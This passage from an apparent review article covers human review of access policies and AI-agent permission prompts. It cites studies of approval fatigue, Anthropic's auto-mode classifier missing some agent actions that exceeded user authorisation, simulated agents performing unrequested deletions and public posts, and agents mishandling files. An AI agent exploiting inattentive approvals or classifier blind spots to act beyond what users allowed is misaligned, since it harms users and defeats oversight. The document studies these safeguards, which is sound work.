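*Multiview* presents a tool that supplies the missing information. For a refused request, it lists the settings responsible, several changes that would allow the request, and how each change would affect access across the whole system. In a test with 20 participants and five real problems, the tool reduced the share of insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0%. However, it correctly diagnosed only 89 of 112 real failures.

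### Approving mined rules one at a time

Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, asked 39 people to restrict two programs on Linux. One was the Opera web browser. The other was a Tetris game that secretly behaved like a Trojan horse and tried to reach passwords, private files and system settings. Each participant used three systems:

- With SELinux, they generated rules from the program's behaviour, using command-line tools that included `audit2allow`.
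- With AppArmor, they ran the program, and a wizard then showed them a rule for each thing it had accessed, which they could allow or deny.
- With FBAC-LSM, they chose what the program was for, such as "Game" or "Web Browser", and filled in details such as where it could save files.

The results for the game were:

| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who got a policy enforced | 2 of 9 | 27 of 38 | 32 of 39 |
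| Enforced policies that let the game run | 2 of 2 | 19 of 27 | 32 of 32 |
| Sensitive resources the game could still reach, on average | | 14.5 | 6.0 |

The SELinux column is small mainly because an existing policy for the game stopped 22 participants from creating their own.

AppArmor's wizard is a form of policy mining with human review, and the review mostly failed. Schreuders and colleagues report that 74% of participants with an enforced policy let the game read the file of password hashes. The true figure may be lower, because the reported percentages fit a total of 38 (all the AppArmor users) better than a total of 27 (those with enforced policies). If the 74% counts the other 11 users as having allowed access, about 17 of the 27 (63%) allowed it. Those who noticed nothing suspicious included security professionals and Linux administrators, and some participants clicked "Allow" as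 fast as they could.

To judge a rule that lets the game write to `/etc/hosts`, a user has to know what that file does and whether a game needs it. FBAC-LSM asks whether the program is a game, which most people can answer. Schreuders and colleagues built FBAC-LSM themselves but didn't tell the participants that they had.

Opera behaved properly while AppArmor recorded it, so accepting every rule mined from the recording did little harm. The enforced AppArmor policies for Opera were slightly tighter than those from FBAC-LSM, but many of them stopped the browser from working.

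### How often users approve an agent's requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%, while users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. How they respond to dangerous commands matters more.

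Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so people may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The classifier also made mistakes in the March tests, where it missed 17% of 52 real-session actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to.

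Surveys suggest that many developers know they don't review every request closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that even among developers who closely reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Most respondents to that survey knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, but this knowledge wasn't associated with more careful approval.

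Reading more slowly doesn't help if the prompt doesn't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

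These results cast doubt on Progent's 0% attack success rate, which was based on the assumption of a careful reviewer. Progent requires approval fairly rarely, which should reduce fatigue, but Anthropic's testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session. Parkinson and colleagues expect users with narrow permissions to approve broad increases so they can keep working.

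### Users who write their own rules

A user could also make some decisions in advance. Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action individually. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

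| | User decides every action | Model screens actions | User's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. "Never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, but people chose "never" only 16 times.

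Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. Nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they were probably happy for it to do so. But 17 of the 29 rule-writers who were asked also let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 15 of 31 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of the rule-writers joined later and weren't randomly assigned, which weakens the comparison between groups. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rule-writers and the group that decided every action was statistically reliable.

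The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Clear prompts are therefore not enough, at least when they interrupt a task the user wants to finish.

### Reading a policy and comparing two versions

Kumar and colleagues point out that mined rules are hard to read for the managers who know what the organisation wants. People with technical training find policies hard to read too. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), 41 graduate students and software engineers did two auditing tasks. The policy in the first task had several narrow statements surrounding a wildcard that opened every storage bucket in an AWS account. Only 25 participants correctly listed what the policy allowed, even though that was what they had been asked to find.

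In the second task, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 18 participants recognised that the new version added no access, and only 16 recognised that it removed none.

The participants then repeated both tasks with a tool that calculates which resources a policy allows and expresses them as a pattern. This pattern can be thousands of characters long, so a language model writes a shorter one. A model counter then measures how closely the two agree, and the tool shows the exact pattern if the short one differs too much. With the tool, all 41 participants listed the full scope of the first policy. In the comparison task, 39 recognised that nothing had been added and 38 that nothing had been removed.

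Everyone used the raw policies first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but the improvement is probably too large for practice to explain most of it. The comparison contained no real changes, so the test shows that summaries prevent false alarms, but not that people would recognise a harmful addition.

### What AutoCedar's readers judged

Vatsa and colleagues showed 14 participants a requirement, an access request and extracts from two Cedar policies, one generated by AutoCedar and the other directly by a model, without revealing which was which. The participants chose the policy that handled the request better, or neither. Of 98 answers, 82 favoured AutoCedar's policy, eight favoured the other policy, and eight were ties or "neither".

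The readers preferred AutoCedar's policies, but this does not show that they could find errors in them. A reader can correctly choose the better of two policies even when both are wrong. The participants also received the request to consider and a second policy for comparison, whereas a reviewer usually has to think of the request and has only one policy. The 98 answers came from only 14 people and two scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 98 independent judgements would.

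The study doesn't support AutoCedar's accuracy figures either. A language model approved the conditions in the tests behind those figures, and a person might have approved more or fewer of the wrong ones. Vatsa and colleagues say their study isn't proof of correctness and doesn't yet evaluate human review.

### One bad rule in four forms

The form in which a reviewer sees a rule affects what they have to notice. In the music album example, suppose the generator translates "Band members may download any track" as:

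```
permit (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { principal.role == "band member" };
```

This also lets in members of other bands. The musician could review the rule in four ways:

| Form of review | What the musician sees | What the musician has to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole policy | This rule among all the others, in Cedar | `role` doesn't identify a band, and no other rule makes up for this |
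| Single statement | The original sentence beside "Users with the role 'band member' may download any track" | The second sentence includes other bands |
| Example request | "Leo, who plays in another band, downloads a track from your album. Allowed." | Only that this is unwanted |
| Difference from the previous version | "Newly allowed: members of other bands can download your tracks" | Only that this is unwanted |

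Reviewing single statements takes less reading than reviewing a whole policy, but the two sentences here look almost identical. Reviewers who see one statement at a time also miss faults that depend on other rules, as in AWS's refund example.

A model can reduce how many statements people have to read. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model compared generated rules with the sentences they came from and sent 75 of 714 sentences to a person. This check caught 26 of 31 real errors, but the test didn't measure whether people then recognised them. The model might well pass the band rule, because the original sentence doesn't specify which band either.

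An example request is the easiest form to judge, but it covers only one case, which someone has to choose. A request from a member of the musician's own band would make the faulty rule look correct. A solver could find Leo's request only if somebody had already thought of both readings of "band members". People may judge such examples better than an agent's permission prompts, because no task is on hold until they answer, but none of these studies tested that.

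A list of differences works well if the previous version was right and a program calculates the changes in access. A text comparison would show only that `principal.role == "band member"` had replaced `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)`, which a reviewer could easily mistake for tidying up.
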